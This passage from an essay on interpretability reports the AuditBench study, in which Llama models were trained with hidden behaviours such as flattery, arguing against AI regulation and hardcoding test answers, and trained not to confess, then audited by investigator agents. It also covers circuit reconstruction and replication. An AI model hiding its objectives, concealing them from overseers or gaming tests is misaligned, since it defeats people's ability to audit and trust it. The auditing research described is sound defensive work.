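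The success rates may not carry over to other models, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agents. The agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not, so they are an imperfect guide to which tools would help people. The agents couldn't ask the toolmakers for advice, but Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who knew the tools well, helped to prepare them for the task. Finding a model's objective also requires much less understanding than having a theory of the network. A team can discover that a model flatters its raters without being able to explain how it does so or how to change it safely.

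### Having the evidence and missing the answer

A game with one model cannot show which tools help in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights, to have hidden behaviours. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or arguing against AI regulation. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

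The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that Anthropic has since improved on. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and usually had one more tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool and finished with ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
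|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with automatic varied inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling with automatic varied inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatic varied inputs | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside a conversation. User sampling has it write what a user might say, and prefilling has it continue an answer that the agent has begun. These three tools don't need access to the model's internals, but steering towards honesty does, because it changes the network's activity by adding a direction associated with honest answers.

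The researchers built the catalog from sparse autoencoders that the company Goodfire had published. They ran 50 general prompts through each model, listed the most active features at every token, and removed lists that did not form a coherent theme. The catalog gave the agent little benefit on any type of model, and the agent did about as well with ordinary chat.

The catalog did help in one case, where a model argued against AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight with the catalog, because features about AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy. But three other tools each raised the count to 14 or 15, and two of them needed no access to the model's internals.

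Another case is closer to Naur's story of the two compiler teams. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The agent's list of features included a directly relevant one, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

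Sheshadri and colleagues had also tested the tools without an investigator agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output pointed to the true behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The judge only had to compare the output with a known answer, while the agent had to think of it. Group B had the same difficulty with group A's documentation.

This gap also appears outside feature catalogs. One model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for ordinary flattery, even though it sometimes received written summaries that explicitly described the behaviour. A more capable agent might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. Goodfire also made its catalog for Llama as Meta had released it, before the researchers trained in the hidden behaviours, so the catalog may have lacked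 features that would have revealed them. Maintainers have the same problem with documents written for an earlier version of a program.

Other ways of looking inside a network can work better than a catalog. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a network's activity before and after extra training. The agent inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This comparison requires the earlier version of the network, just as a maintainer needs the old code to see what a colleague changed.

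The results fit Naur's fourth claim, that people cannot re-establish a theory from documents alone, but they give it little support, because a list of active features is very little documentation. They do not test his third claim, about contact. To test it, the researchers could let some agents ask a few questions of an experienced interpretability researcher who did not know the hidden behaviour. If those agents made much better use of the same list, the missing knowledge would have been how to read it.

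### Rebuilding curve detectors

Someone who rebuilds part of a network has to know how its pieces work together, as well as what they respond to. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt part of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Some of its neurons are curve detectors, which respond to curved edges facing a particular way. They studied the weights to find out how the network builds these detectors from earlier neurons that detect lines and edges. They then used the same ideas to set the weights of a new network by hand, without training it.

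The researchers showed both networks artificial curves of many sizes and orientations, and the handmade neurons responded approximately as the originals did. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the main mechanism. It is better evidence than a convincing diagram, which can leave out a step that a working network needs.

According to the paper's credits, Chris Olah first understood how the network builds curve detectors, and he also made the artificial network. Nick Cammarata, who worked out the details of the mechanism, then expanded that understanding. They could fill gaps in their written account from memory without noticing, so the artificial network is not evidence that a reader could have built one from that account. A test of Naur's fourth claim would have to be what programmers call a "clean-room" reconstruction, done by people who have seen only a description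 and never the original.

Such a test would also need a second team that had not read the description, because somebody who knows image processing could probably design a curve detector out of line detectors without having heard of InceptionV1. Researchers could tell one team only that the neurons detect curves, give the other team the full article, and compare how closely each team's neurons match the originals. The comparison would be most informative for odd responses that no sensible designer would have chosen, since a team could hardly get those right without the article.

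Mehta and colleagues' AI agent rebuilt tiny networks from short descriptions, which comes closer to a clean-room test. But the new networks only had to give the right answers, not work in the same way as the originals, and the agent might have been able to build them without the descriptions.

### Reproducing circuits in other networks

Many more people have reused the method for drawing attribution graphs. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built a software library for it with Decode Research, and Anthropic released the library in May 2025. The research group EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and Goodfire wrote its own version for internal use. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from these organisations and Google DeepMind describe the results in a joint report. By the time of the report, users had drawn more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

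The groups reproduced many of the original findings. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also contained shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin, as did the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This shows that other people can use the method and that the pattern occurs in more than one model. But nobody outside Anthropic can use the method to check the original graph, because the company has not published Haiku's weights.

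Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer must be greater than 11. Michael Hanna and two colleagues had described a circuit for this task in 2023. Goodfire's graph showed a somewhat different one, made up of many rules of thumb. One feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it favoured larger numbers. Another favoured even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* concludes that the results support the method but hint at differences in how such tools divide up a computation.

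The difference may come from the transcoder rather than from GPT-2. Transcoders learn to use few features at a time, which encourages features that apply only to particular inputs. Studying graphs for inputs with many different years might reveal a more general rule.

Addition raises the same difficulty. The graphs contain features for particular combinations of numbers, like entries in a table. Using other methods, Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence that networks arrange numbers along a helix and add them by operations similar to trigonometry. A number's height on the helix can represent its size, and its position around the circle can represent its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge in their joint report that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into separate features. Someone who had only the graphs could predict the network's answers quite well and still misunderstand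 how it represents numbers in general.

The collaborators also changed the method. They compared many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 and confirmed that the kind Anthropic had used, in which a feature can write to several later layers, generally worked better than a simpler kind that handles each layer separately, though the difference was not dramatic. Adding a direct connection that bypasses the features reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score. To run these experiments, they had to understand what the method was for as well as how to use it.

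But they had more than documents to work from. Lindsey and Ameisen, who had developed the method, helped write the joint report, as did Hanna, whose earlier account of GPT-2 differed from Goodfire's. The Anthropic fellows who built the first public library had the method's developers close by. The successful laser builders Collins studied had similar contacts, but he also found people who had tried without them and failed. A joint report by successful groups is unlikely to include such failures, so we cannot tell from it whether contact was necessary or just convenient.

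### Do tools carry more than diagrams?

Some catalogs came without software for testing them. OpenAI's *Microscope* is a collection of images showing every significant layer and neuron of eight vision networks. OpenAI hoped it would let other researchers study neurons quickly and share what they saw. A reader can learn from the images what a neuron seems to detect, but not what would happen if she switched it off.

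The main argument for sharing software is that readers can use it to ask questions its makers never considered. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Neuronpedia's users could now intervene on a graph's features as well as look at them. Someone who doubts that a feature means "Texas" can suppress it and see whether the answer changes, or try a prompt that is not in any paper. This matters because Naur's strongest point was that nobody can write a document that answers every later question.

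Software can also contain details that a diagram's author would not think to mention. GPT-2's activity is unusually large at the first token of a prompt, which distorted the collaborators' measurements, so they put an extra marker token at the start of each prompt and left it out of the analysis. Someone who runs their code avoids this problem without having to know about it, but a reader rebuilding their work from a diagram might lose weeks to it.

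AuditBench offers some evidence that software can carry know-how too. Agents with the plain text-completion tool did not use it in two-thirds of their runs, and they succeeded no more often than agents without it. The success rate rose to 58 percent when the researchers made the tool try many varied inputs itself, so the agents did not have to learn that practice.

However, a user who gets a result this way may not understand it. Someone who doesn't know why the extra marker token is there may remove it as clutter, or keep it for a network that doesn't need it. The same is true of a developer who accepts working code from an AI without reading it. Graph-drawing software also leaves much of the judgement to its user, who has to choose a revealing prompt, decide which features belong together and notice when a label is wrong. The joint report comes with a two-part video tutorial on reading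 the graphs, evidently to help newcomers by showing them how it is done. This is close to what Naur recommended for new programmers.

Shared software can also spread its mistakes to everyone who uses it. If a published transcoder lacks a feature for some concept, every graph that relies on that transcoder will lack it too. Because the seven thousand graphs can share errors in this way, the separate libraries by EleutherAI and Goodfire are better evidence that the original findings did not depend on an error in one program.

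Finally, software needs people to maintain it. In May 2023, OpenAI published code for labelling neurons automatically. The project index Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the code to March 2024 and counted 15 unresolved issues that September. The record does not show whether OpenAI had abandoned the code or was finished with it, a common uncertainty with quiet open-source projects. A printed diagram does not need this maintenance, and a catalog of a fixed network does not go out of date as long as somebody keeps a copy of the network.

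The circuit-tracing software is still in use. Neuronpedia (2026) reports that Hanna has extended the original library to work with transcoders trained by researchers at Meta, and lists a community project for replicating interpretability papers. In Naur's terms, this software is alive, because people who understand it are still changing it. To test whether people can gain that understanding from the software itself, researchers could give the code and papers to a group that has never spoken to the software's makers and ask the group to adapt the method to a new kind of network.
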